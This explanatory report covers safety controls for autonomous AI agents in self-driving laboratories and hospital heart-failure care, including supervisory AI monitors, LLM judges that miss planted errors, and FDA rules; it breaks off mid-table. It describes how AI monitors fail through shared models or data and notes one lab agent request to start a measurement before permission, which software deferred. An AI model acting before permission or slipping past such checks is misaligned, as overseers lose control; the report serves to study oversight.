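At Kaiser, a remote nurse, a response nurse and a doctor consider an alert before anyone changes the patient's treatment. An agent that controls a laboratory instrument may act without any human review, because its output is a command that a machine carries out. A wrong command can use up the only sample of a material, break the instrument or burn someone nearby. Some changes, such as heating a flask, can be reversed, but software can't remove a reagent once it has been added.

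Even a harmless mistake can waste a lot of research time. The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator whose X-rays supply more than 40 experimental stations. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* that any interruption of its beam typically delays dozens of experiments by at least 30 minutes, and possibly by several hours.

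In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a loop, using the results of each round to choose the next. A robot that works through a fixed list of samples doesn't qualify. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, long before LLMs. An LLM can write new procedures and interpret unexpected results, but this also makes its commands harder to predict.

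### A heater with a dead sensor

In an invented case, an agent is running a reaction in toluene, which boils at about 111 °C. It has set the heater to 80 °C, and the flask is warming by 2 °C a minute. At 14:00 the temperature sensor stops updating, and the software keeps showing the last reading, 62 °C. The heater's controller uses the same reading, so it keeps heating after the flask passes 80 °C at 14:09. If the rate stayed the same, the toluene would start to boil at about 14:25. At 14:05, the agent concludes that the heater is too weak and sends a command to raise the setting to 90 °C.

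In a well-protected laboratory, the command first has to be on a list of permitted actions. With *PUDA* (2026), software that connects agents to laboratory equipment, an agent can choose a named command and fill in its settings, but it can't rewrite the code that moves the hardware. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a stricter default, in which the agent can run only simulated experiments until someone changes a setting to allow real ones. A laboratory can also leave its most dangerous equipment unconnected to the agent. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a Duke University experiment that traps single charged atoms and molecules, but not to the oven that supplies the atoms. The command in the example passes because setting a heater is an ordinary action.

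### Limits on values

The software then compares the requested value with preset limits. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example description of a heater that accepts any temperature from 4 to 150 °C. The request for 90 °C is inside that range, but so is 140 °C, which would be far too hot for toluene. The limits therefore have to suit the experiment as well as the heater.

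Limiting each setting to a single range is often not enough. In *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tunes ion sources, which produce beams for heating fusion machines. Their software limits each setting and how far most settings can move between one firing, or "shot", and the next. It also keeps one voltage between 4% and 10% of another and excludes combinations that caused electrical breakdowns. If a proposal breaks a limit, the software returns it to the LLM with the reason, and after repeated failures it calls the operator.

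Fixed limits are harder to apply when the agent writes its own code, as it does in the Duke experiment. Wang and colleagues' software runs each script in a simulation first and compares every operation with the limits for that device. It blocked none of the 631 realistic calibration scripts in a test set. However, the simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so if a script has one instruction for a bright reading and another for a dark one, the simulation runs only the second. The software therefore can't guarantee the safety of scripts that react to measurements while they run. The agent can still react to measurements between scripts, because the software checks each new script.

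### The instrument's current state

The request for 90 °C is on the list and within the limits, so only a check of the current state can stop it. If the sensor normally reports every five seconds, a reading that is five minutes old should block any command that depends on it. In Shi and colleagues' system, if the beam current measurement is missing, the software sends no new settings and prompts the operator to step in.

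The software can catch a sensor that is stuck on one number but still sends fresh time stamps by comparing its readings with the heater's recent activity. Five minutes of heating should have warmed the flask by about 10 °C, so an unchanged reading of 62 °C means that either the heater or the sensor has failed.

The heater is still following the old command, so blocking the new one doesn't make the flask safe. At 14:05 the flask is at 72 °C, and the controller will keep heating it as long as the controller's reading is 62 °C. A safety check that runs only when the agent sends a command would miss this. Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that works independently of the agent and keeps running while a reaction heats or cools. If a reading goes stale or a device stops sending its regular signal, the monitor blocks further commands and starts a preset safe response.

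### Approval, interlocks and stopping

Human approval would probably not have helped with the heater, because a chemist who received the request at 14:05 would have seen the same 62 °C reading and might well have approved it. Approval works better when the person can see something the agent can't, such as a flask that is already bubbling, or when someone must judge whether an experiment is worth an expensive sample. Too many routine requests can also cause a form of alarm fatigue.

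The approval also has to come from a person. *La Agente Óptima* opens a confirmation window on the robot's own computer, where the agent can't reach it through its network connection. Wang and colleagues require an operator's permission for steps that could damage hardware irreversibly, and let the software approve the rest.

An interlock is a safeguard that works regardless of what the software does. A separate thermostat with its own sensor could cut the heater's power at 100 °C, which the flask would reach at 14:19. Some processes are too fast for any other safeguard. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of flash heating, which can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. It also recommends passive devices, such as discs that burst to relieve pressure, because they still work if the whole control system fails.

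Some equipment may need to stay on during a safe stop. If the reaction gives off heat, the stirrer and the cooling water should keep running while the heater and the supply of reagents stop. Zhang and colleagues' example description therefore includes a fallback for the heater, which is to set a safe temperature. That works at 14:05, because the controller reads 62 °C and a safe setting of 20 °C makes it stop heating. But if the sensor had stuck at 15 °C, just after the start, the controller would have kept heating because the reading would never have reached 20 °C. Cutting power to the heater is therefore safer when the sensor is in doubt.

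Resending an unconfirmed command can be more dangerous than resending an alert. A repeated heater setting does no harm, but if the agent repeats an instruction to add 5 millilitres of acid, the flask may receive 10. Zhang and colleagues propose giving each command an identifier so that software can recognise a duplicate. They also propose marking irreversible steps so that the software can require higher-level approval for them or refuse to repeat them automatically.

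### When returning no value is safer

A self-driving laboratory can also go wrong without a dangerous command, by choosing its next experiment on the basis of a bad number. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, tested an agent meant to prevent this. They used spectra from 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, that a self-driving laboratory had grown earlier. An ordinary program calculates each film's Urbach energy, a measure of optical quality, from how sharply the film begins to absorb light as the energy of the light increases. Just below the energy at which strong absorption begins, the logarithm of the absorption should follow a straight line:

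ln α = *E* / *E*ᵤ + *C*

Here α is the absorption, *E* is the energy of the light, *E*ᵤ is the Urbach energy and *C* is a constant. The program searches for a stretch of at least eight points that a line fits with an R² of at least 0.995 (a perfect fit is 1). It found one in 183 of the 203 spectra.

The agent, which used the LLM GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed each spectrum separately. It could adjust a few of the program's settings up to three times, but it could not change the data or do the calculation itself. It kept all 183 existing results, repaired 16 of the 20 failures and returned no value for the other four. In one repair, it got a good fit by moving the upper end of the fitted range by 0.02 electronvolts. The result stayed between 0.519 and 0.558 electronvolts when the agent varied the range slightly. One of the four films left without a value had no clear absorption edge, only broad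 shoulders and changes of slope. If the settings had been loosened enough, the program could have fitted a line to that curve too, but the line's slope would have had no physical meaning.

Returning no value was the safe result because the laboratory used the Urbach energy to choose how to grow the next films. A false value that looked good would have led later experiments towards poor growing conditions, and nothing in the results would have shown that it was false. Staff can see when a value is missing, and they may have to repeat a measurement or lose one film.

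The 16 repairs are less certain. In nine of them, the agent only lowered the required R², to between 0.989 and 0.994, so the resulting values depend on its judgement that a slightly worse fit was good enough. The agent also accepted every number that the program produced, and Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that their test can't show whether the agent would notice a wrong one. All the spectra came from an archive, so no laboratory has yet grown a film based on these decisions.

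### Eight hours without a message

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that worked with a real instrument. Chemists had prepared 28 small reactions to compare six ways of making a dye. The instrument separated each mixture and identified its molecules by their mass. A researcher approved the goal, the method, the number of measurements and the samples, then switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then chose the order of the measurements and submitted them without asking each time. A simple background program activated it when new data arrived, much like the arrangement that worked best in SentinelBench.

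The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It flagged two samples as probable failed transfers, and neither gave usable data. It also flagged one measurement as poor, and Liu and colleagues excluded it when calculating how much dye each reaction had made. The agent's ranking of the six methods matched the ranking from a conventional analysis.

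The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of its requests. Six of these were duplicates, two clashed with another session that was using the instrument, two tried to create a campaign that already existed, and one arrived when the queue was full. The last tried to start a measurement before the researcher had given permission. The agent never asked for an unapproved method, so the run showed that the checks catch duplicate and conflicting requests on a shared instrument but hardly tested how they handle dangerous ones. The checks also don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

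People bypassed the limits more easily than the agent did. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign's record, without approval. A laboratory that wants its staff to respect the approval step has to provide a quick way to make ordinary changes.

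Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new measurements and keep the agent from waking until a person releases it. Liu and colleagues also deferred a test in which a preset warning sign triggers a pause and a call for someone to decide whether to continue. That is the most important missing test for an agent that works alone for eight hours.

The limits also affected how the agent searched. Liu and colleagues replayed the data with a simulated instrument that released each result only when the agent asked for it. The agent usually reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But in the one run that allowed enough measurements for all 28 samples, it measured them in order and reached the best one at the 21st.

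### What starts the agent

The Advanced Light Source agent works in a control system with more than 230,000 variables, such as magnet settings and temperatures. In Hellert and colleagues' main example, a user asked it to open and close the gap in each of a set of special magnets while measuring the size of the beam. The agent found the right variables, looked up three days of past values, wrote the scripts and ran the measurement. An operator had to approve every command that changed a setting. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

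However, the agent starts work only when a user prompts it. If a user asks it to monitor the beam current, it creates a live display that the control room operators watch. The Duke agent also starts from short prompts, but it then runs many rounds of measurement and correction. It needed advice when it kept refining an approach that could no longer improve, and this weakness would matter more if it worked unattended.

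Shi and colleagues' agent comes closer to running by itself. Tuning a large ion source can take weeks or months, because its condition changes in ways that nobody can measure directly. In three consecutive shots with identical settings, the current was 41.5, 0 and 33.7 amperes. After each shot, conventional code extracts numbers from the recordings, and an LLM proposes the next settings using the last ten shots and similar past cases. If the proposal passes the checks, the software sends it to the machine. An operator watches but doesn't approve each shot. Across five sources, 86.8% of 409 shots produced a beam. That rate alone doesn't show whether an experienced operator would have done better.

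| Agent | What starts a new round | Who approves its commands | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Light Source | A user's prompt | An operator, for every changed setting | A working accelerator |
| Duke trapped-ion experiment | A prompt, then its own results | Software, or a person for sensitive steps | A working experiment |
| Dye screening | New data | A researcher, once per campaign, then software | A real instrument, in one campaign |
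| Ion-source tuning | Data from the last shot | Software, with an operator watching | Five real ion sources |
| Spectral analysis | A new spectrum | Nobody, as it sends no commands to equipment | Archived spectra |

The dye-screening and ion-source agents count as monitoring agents during a campaign, because new data are enough to make them act. But a person started each campaign and set its goal. None of the five was on standby to detect a fault in otherwise normal operation and begin a response.

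Older forms of automation do act without a prompt, for example in tokamaks, fusion machines that use magnets to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. The control system has to adjust the magnets many times a second. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) notes that controllers trained by trial and error have already controlled plasmas in real tokamaks, although its own controller is for offline use. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experimental demonstration on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak. Staff at DIII-D, an American tokamak, helped to deploy the controller described in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026). These controllers are narrow neural networks that adjust a few quantities during each run, so their success is weak evidence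 that an LLM agent could be trusted to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

Accelerator laboratories are generally more cautious. According to Miceli and colleagues, Fermilab's control system manages over 500,000 devices, settings and readings, but most of its automation is at level 1 or below on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 1 includes simple feedback loops and scripts that scan the beam in a fixed way. Software that searches for better settings on its own is at level 2 and has mostly stayed in development, under expert supervision. The laboratory expects LLMs to help staff find information, write code and answer questions about alerts.

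Agents that start responding to a fault on their own exist mainly as designs. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a monitoring agent finds the fault with statistical tests, an LLM plans a way back to normal operation, and other agents simulate and check the plan. The monitoring agent ignores the disturbance expected after a correction unless it breaks a hard safety limit, because it might otherwise mistake that disturbance for a new fault. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to re-created case studies of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. *Onnes* (2026) simulates the cooling equipment of a quantum computer and gives one agent a veto over commands, so that another agent's wrong diagnosis can't by itself shut down a magnet.

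### Two proposed frameworks

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, combines three kinds of protection. The first is a set of operating limits for the whole laboratory, covering such things as temperature, pressure, robot movements and which chemicals may meet. The second is a control barrier function, a formula that restricts the equipment more tightly as it approaches a limit. For a heater with a limit of 100 °C, it could take the form

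rate of warming ≤ γ × (100 − *T*)

where *T* is the current temperature and γ is a constant that engineers choose. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the flask may warm by up to 4 °C a minute at 60 °C, 2 °C a minute at 80 °C and 0.5 °C a minute at 95 °C. When the agent asks for more, the software reduces the command by as little as possible instead of refusing it. The flask then never passes 100 °C, provided that *T* is correct. With a dead sensor stuck at 62 °C, the formula would allow 3.8 °C a minute indefinitely, so it would not have prevented the overheating.

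The third protection is a fixed sequence for each command. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the result and compares it with the limits. If the result is within the limits, the software carries out the command and confirms that the intended change happened. *Safe-SDL* illustrates this with an agent that issued a command to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command, and the agent proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

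A simulation can make that prediction only if it models the reaction well. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions for new reactions, but new reactions are often the reason for building a self-driving laboratory. The framework has already influenced *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), which adopts the same kind of limits for its own simulated checks.

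Zhang and colleagues' framework, published in October by a team that overlaps with *Safe-SDL*'s, adds a detailed record of every action. The software would log the agent's proposal, the safety decision, the command as sent, the device's acknowledgement, its completion and any attempt to reverse it. Each entry would link to the ones that led to it. After the heater incident, an investigator could tell from this record whether the agent had made a bad request, the safety check had relied on a stale reading, or the heater had failed to carry out a correct command.

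| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| *Safe-SDL*'s limits, barrier functions and command sequence | Described, with examples from existing systems; results from deployment left to later versions |
| Zhang and colleagues' basic control software, device connections and log | Built; full replay test still to come |
| Their detailed record linking each action to its causes | Proposed |
| Their AI model for moving robots and operating instruments | Designed but not trained |
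| Their independent safety monitor | Proposed; safety tests on hardware still to come |

Nearly all the evidence from real equipment concerns simpler protections, such as lists of permitted actions, value limits and approvals. Zhang and colleagues plan to test their safety monitor by deliberately causing faults, including overheating and lost connections. They would measure how many hazardous actions the monitor stops, how many normal ones it blocks by mistake, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. A laboratory that already has an agent could start by having it heat a flask of water, unplugging the temperature sensor partway through the run and timing how long the heating continues.

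## Supervising an agent after it goes live

Unplugging a sensor tests how an agent handles one fault on one occasion. Once the agent works every day, someone has to keep checking its decisions, and there may be far too many to check. Suppose an agent manages medication for 5,000 people with heart failure and reviews each patient once a day. If a clinician spent two minutes checking each decision, one day's decisions would take 167 hours to check, so the hospital would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If nobody checks and the agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 decisions, it will make an average of five a day, or about 1,800 a year.

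Clinicians treat heart failure with four classes of drug, which they introduce and increase over months while monitoring the patient's blood pressure and blood tests. Rahul Deo, a co-founder of Atman Health, warns that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm (quoted in Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*).

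### Checking a random sample

The hospital could review a random sample of decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error in a sample of *n* is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is 2,995. For other rare errors, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the error rate.

Reviewing a random sample of 3,000 decisions takes 100 hours. If reviewers check 100 decisions a day, they need a month, during which the agent makes about 150 errors. The sample can therefore reveal a persistent weakness, but it does little to protect patients whose cases fall outside it. If reviewers find no errors in the 3,000 decisions, the true error rate is probably below one in 1,000, but that could still mean several errors a day.

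The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss one in five, they need to review about 3,700 decisions. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. An agent that has misread one patient's kidney function may repeat the mistake every day, so the hospital learns much less from 3,000 decisions about 50 patients than from 3,000 decisions about 3,000 patients.

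The sample that reviewers check has to include the agent's decisions to do nothing, though on a ward nearly all of these will be obviously right. Reviewers can find missed deteriorations faster by also looking at every patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and without an alert from the agent.

### Checking the riskiest decisions

Suppose that 250 of the day's 5,000 decisions start a drug or raise a dose, and that three of the five errors are among them. Reviewing all 250 would take a clinician a little over eight hours and, if done before the changes took effect, might stop all three errors. A random daily sample of 250 would include one error every four days on average.

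Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, favour this kind of approval for high-impact actions. In their example of an agent that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, a person must consent before any dose changes. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, similarly proposes that agents prepare low-risk work for clinicians to review, and that high-risk steps include "cognitive friction" to make people stop and think.

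Requiring approval delays treatment. It also exposes reviewers to automation bias, because 247 of the 250 proposals are right. The hospital can measure how carefully reviewers check by planting a few wrong proposals, provided the software stops those proposals from reaching a patient. Dinc and Ardic also suggest tracking how often staff override the agent. Without planted errors, a falling override rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped checking its proposals.

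Clinicians should define "high-risk" with fixed rules instead of letting the agent classify its own decisions. An agent that overlooked a high potassium result would probably classify the resulting dose increase as routine. The hospital still needs to review a random sample of the other 4,750 decisions, which contain the remaining two errors.

### Widening authority in stages

A hospital can start with a silent trial, then let the agent propose changes for approval, and later let it make small changes itself. The agent moves up a stage only after passing a test that the hospital chose in advance, such as 3,000 approved decisions without a serious error.

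An agent that makes one serious error in 2,000 decisions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing that test, which requires 3,000 decisions without a serious error. Allowing one error in about 4,750 decisions gives the hospital the same protection and raises this agent's chance of passing to 31%, but reviewers have to check about 1,750 more decisions.

The evidence also stops applying if the developer replaces the underlying model, because the old agent made those 3,000 decisions. The hospital should then move the new agent back a stage until it has passed some of the same tests. Frequent updates may therefore keep an agent at a low level of authority, or tempt the hospital to skip the tests.

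### Logs that let someone reconstruct a decision

Suppose that on Monday afternoon the agent raises a patient's dose of a drug that can increase potassium, and on Thursday the patient arrives at the emergency department with dangerously high potassium. The record contains a high result dated Monday morning, but the laboratory was late and the result did not reach the record until Tuesday. An investigator will probably think the agent ignored the result unless the log contains the data that the agent had received when it raised the dose.

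The log also needs to include the version of the model and its instructions, every request to the record system and the reply, the final command, and the name of anyone who approved or changed it. Rerunning the LLM is no substitute for the log, because it may give a different answer.

Atman Health has designed its heart-failure agent to make its decisions easier to investigate. According to Hodson, an LLM reads the records and talks to patients, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decisions. The engine records the logic, evidence and hazard level behind each recommendation. It should always return the same answer for the same inputs, so an investigator can repeat a decision exactly. But the LLM may misread a record before the engine receives the information, so the log has to cover that step too.

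Detailed logs cost money to store, and they put sensitive data in another place that the hospital has to protect. They also help only if someone has time to read them.

### Switching the agent off

Turning the agent off prevents new errors but also interrupts care. If the agent raised 200 patients' doses last week and planned a blood test for each, someone needs a list of those patients and their test dates. Someone also has to take over the 250 drug starts and dose increases the agent handled each day. A clinician working out each one from scratch might need ten minutes, or about 42 hours a day for all of them. Many of these changes can wait a few days, so a small team could cope if it knew which ones were urgent.

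A hospital can practise shutting the agent down on a quiet weekday. Staff would time how long the agent keeps sending commands after it is switched off and how long they take to get the list of pending tests, then check that each test has a named person responsible for it. On a surgical ward, they would also confirm that the fixed alarms still work and that nurses return to their normal rounds. A partial shutdown is often better than a complete one, because an agent that has started to choose wrong doses may still be useful for reporting that a patient is gaining weight.

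### ADVOCATE

ADVOCATE, the US heart-failure programme, includes most of these methods and adds a supervisory agent, a second AI system that checks the first. ARPA-H announced the awards in September 2026. The programme will cost $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first year.

| Organisation | Role | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Heart-failure agent | An LLM talks to patients, and a fixed set of rules makes the clinical decisions |
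| Tempus AI | Heart-failure agent | Extends Olivia, its health app, with continuous monitoring and a deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
| UpDoc | Heart-failure agent | An LLM handles the conversation, and rules written by clinicians check each action |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | Checks the other agents in three stages |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Outside evaluation | Assesses technical performance and clinical outcomes |
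| Duke University | Testing in hospitals | Covers five health systems and rural sites, with two brands of record software |
| Kaiser Permanente | Large-scale deployment | Covers 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

These are all plans, and ADVOCATE had reported no results from patients by early December 2026. The agent teams have 24 months to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for authorisation.

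ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), a call for proposals published in January and later amended, gives the original timetable. Outside evaluators would test the agents with simulated patients after nine months. In a second evaluation after 21 months, real people would use the agents, and the evaluators would compare the results with those of cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop teams after each evaluation. The large hospital studies come last, so on this timetable they would begin in late 2028.

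Kaiser Permanente plans to widen the agent's role in stages. Its researchers will first test agents on existing records, then use the accurate ones in care under cardiologists' supervision. A pilot study and a randomised trial of about 2,500 patients will follow. In the trial, half the patients and their doctors will have an agent's help with treatment decisions, and the other half will have the usual tools. The trial should show whether this help benefits patients, but it will be weaker evidence about an agent that changes doses by itself, because the doctors may correct the agent's mistakes.

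The Duke Clinical Research Institute leads a group called SYMPHONY that will evaluate the supervisory agents as well as the agents they check. Manesh Patel, the project's technical lead, says AI in medicine is very promising but largely unproven.

### Stanford's three stages

The team behind STEWARD, Stanford's supervisory agent, will receive $14.9 million, nearly a quarter of ADVOCATE's budget. ARPA-H describes three stages, each using more computing power than the last: a filter for outliers, a set of rules, and an AI auditor that researches the case in depth and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim.

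*Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026) explains what each stage examines. The first compares the patient and the recommendation with data from clinical trials or, if there are none, with past decisions and guidelines. The second checks the facts behind the recommendation, such as the patient's history, the dose and possible drug interactions. The third evaluates the agent's reasoning and gives feedback to improve it.

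Suppose a heart-failure agent proposes a higher dose of a drug that increases potassium, for a patient whose potassium is already high. The first stage might find that few such patients in the trials received a higher dose. The second might apply a rule that forbids raising the dose when potassium is above a certain level. The third could read the whole record and find that the patient had also missed two blood tests.

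Cheap filters keep costs down, but the expensive auditor can catch only the errors that reach it. If the first two stages pass on 60% of the wrong decisions and the auditor detects 95% of those, STEWARD catches 57% overall. The filters are most likely to miss wrong decisions that look ordinary, such as a standard dose increase for a patient whose last letter mentioned fainting. Sending a random sample of ordinary-looking decisions straight to the auditor would help measure how many errors the filters miss.

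Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, told Vuong that several treatments may be correct for the same patient, so the team focuses on detecting the smaller number of wrong ones. His colleague Akshay Chaudhari compared the work to criticism: "It's usually harder to be an artist than to be the critic." Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, however, expects the supervisory agent to be the hardest part of the programme, BenefitsPRO (2026) reports.

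### What the supervisor would decide

In its call for proposals, ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to judge whether each output can go ahead or should go to a clinician. The supervisor must consider the risks of both action and inaction, log everything the clinical agent does, and put that agent into a "safe mode" if its reasoning deteriorates. A hospital would still have to decide what the agent may do in safe mode and who takes over its other tasks. It would also need a rule for when the supervisor stops responding. During such an outage, dose changes should probably wait, while alerts about a patient in danger should go through.

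The stated aim is to remove the need for a clinician to approve each output before treatment, which conflicts with Dinc and Ardic's rule about dose changes. Stanford's researchers describe a more modest aim, a tool that gives physicians more time for specialised decisions.

ARPA-H's targets suggest how much review work a supervisor could save clinicians. By the end of the second year, a heart-failure agent should have a serious error rate below 3%, and the supervisor should be more than 95% accurate in judging it. Suppose both targets apply to single decisions, the systems only just meet them, and the supervisor is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, 300 contain a serious error. The supervisor catches 285 of them and also flags 485 correct decisions. Clinicians then review 770 cases instead of 10,000, but 15 serious errors reach patients. A real agent would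 have to do much better than the targets before it could safely work without approval.

### How well LLMs catch clinical errors

Ghafouri's November 2026 experiment provides the most direct evidence. Six openly available LLMs and a rule-based checker looked for planted errors. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 by AI agents and 56 by scripts, then made 416 copies that each contained one of eight kinds of error and 60 copies with harmless changes.

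Given the full log, the LLMs caught 84% of the errors on average and falsely flagged about 6% of the correct runs. They easily caught wrong patients, units and codes. The table shows the other five kinds of error.

| Planted error | Average LLM | Majority of the six LLMs | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts a test result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
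| Required test skipped | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Action reported but never requested | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Test result misreported | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All eight kinds | 84% | 87% | 71% |

Combining the rule-based checker with the majority of the LLMs raised detection to 97%. The checker and the LLMs have different strengths, which supports Stanford's plan to use both rules and an AI auditor.

The LLMs needed to see what the record system had returned. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the LLMs worse at noticing misreported results, perhaps because the agent's explanations sounded plausible. In nine of 40 sampled cases where an LLM wrongly judged a run safe, it had acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

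Tuning a model for medicine did not guarantee that it would catch overdoses either. MedGemma, which is tuned this way, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five LLMs missed none.

The experiment used short tasks with one known error each, and the largest judge was a medium-sized open model. Stronger models would probably catch more errors. But short tasks can't show whether an LLM would notice that a monitoring agent should have sent an alert three hours earlier.

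### Why two systems may fail together

Ghafouri concludes that adding LLM judges brought little benefit because their errors largely overlapped. If six LLMs each caught 84% of errors independently, at least four would catch a given error about 94% of the time. The actual majority caught 87%. For misreported results, the majority did worse than the average LLM because most of the LLMs missed the same cases.

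The same overlap could undermine a supervisory agent. Suppose a clinical agent makes one harmful error in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor misses 5% of errors, whatever their cause. One decision in 20,000 is then a harmful error that the supervisor misses. But if half of the errors have a cause that also makes the supervisor miss them, and it misses 5% of the rest, the figure is about one in 1,900.

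One such cause is a shared model. If an LLM has learned a wrong fact about a drug, two copies of it will agree on the wrong dose, even if one is told to prescribe and the other to criticise. After accounting for the kind of error, Ghafouri found no sign that judges favoured agents from their own model family. However, the errors were planted rather than made by the models themselves, so the test couldn't show whether a model overlooks its own typical mistakes.

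An agent and a supervisor that share a data feed can make the same mistake even if they use completely different models. If another patient's normal potassium result enters the record, the agent raises the dose, and the supervisor reads the same result and confirms that the reasoning is sound.

ARPA-H recognises part of this risk. In its call for proposals, it asks for the supervisor's model to be developed and trained separately, partly to avoid "AI sycophancy", a tendency to agree too readily. But it also wants the teams to share data and combine their work into one product, and both kinds of agent will learn from the same hospitals' records. OpenAI is a partner in Stanford's project, according to Vuong, and has also joined the initiative led by UpDoc (2026). The two systems may still use different models, but hospitals should ask whether they do.

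A supervisor needs to come from more than just a separate company to be independent of the agent. It should use a different underlying model and get test results directly from the laboratory system, not from the agent's summary. It should also run on separate servers, so that one outage doesn't stop both. Some checks need evidence from outside the record, such as a nurse phoning the patient to ask which tablets they are really taking.

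Someone also has to check the supervisor. If only one decision in 20,000 goes wrong unnoticed, reviewers would have to examine about 60,000 random decisions, or 2,000 hours of work, for a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the supervisor with planted errors takes much less work. If it catches 59 out of 59, the hospital can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors like those. The planted errors should include bad data that both the agent and the supervisor receive, such as another patient's potassium result in a test record, because checking the agent's reasoning will not reveal them.

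## Medical device rules and responsibility

A hospital can decide for itself how closely to supervise an agent, but the law decides whether the maker may sell it without permission. In the United States, the makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices need authorisation from the FDA, and software can be a device if its purpose is to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. To qualify, the software's intended purpose has to meet all four of these criteria:

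1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
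4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients does not qualify, which is one reason why ADVOCATE's heart-failure agents will need FDA authorisation.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January and given a minor correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The corrected guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is not legally binding, but its 32 examples of software that counts as a device show where the agency intends to focus.

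### When readings become a pattern

The FDA defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal. Isolated readings, such as a blood pressure taken at a clinic visit, generally aren't patterns. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Whatever it does with the results, software that analyses continuous or streaming measurements therefore falls outside the exemption.

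The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single reading and a continuous stream, but it does not say how many readings per day make a pattern. In its guidance, hourly heart rates and oxygen levels from a patient's record are a pattern. So are repeated measurements of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, over 24 hours. But in an example about software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure, daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings do not break the rule on patterns, though the software is a device for other reasons. Wards usually take readings every four to eight hours, which falls between the hourly and daily examples.

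### Urgent decisions

An agent that uses only isolated readings can still be a device if someone has to act on its output quickly. The FDA thinks a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also considers the level of automation. The agency bases this reasoning on automation bias, which it expects to be stronger when people are in a hurry.

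An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary information from the patient's record. Most monitoring agents have the same difficulty because they are meant to make someone act sooner. Better explanations wouldn't solve this. ICUGuardian writes out the reasons for its alerts, but a nurse whose patient may be bleeding still has little time to check them.

### Three versions of one agent

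Suppose a company sells three versions of an agent for the surgical ward. The guidance has close parallels for all of them.

| Version | Closest FDA examples | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
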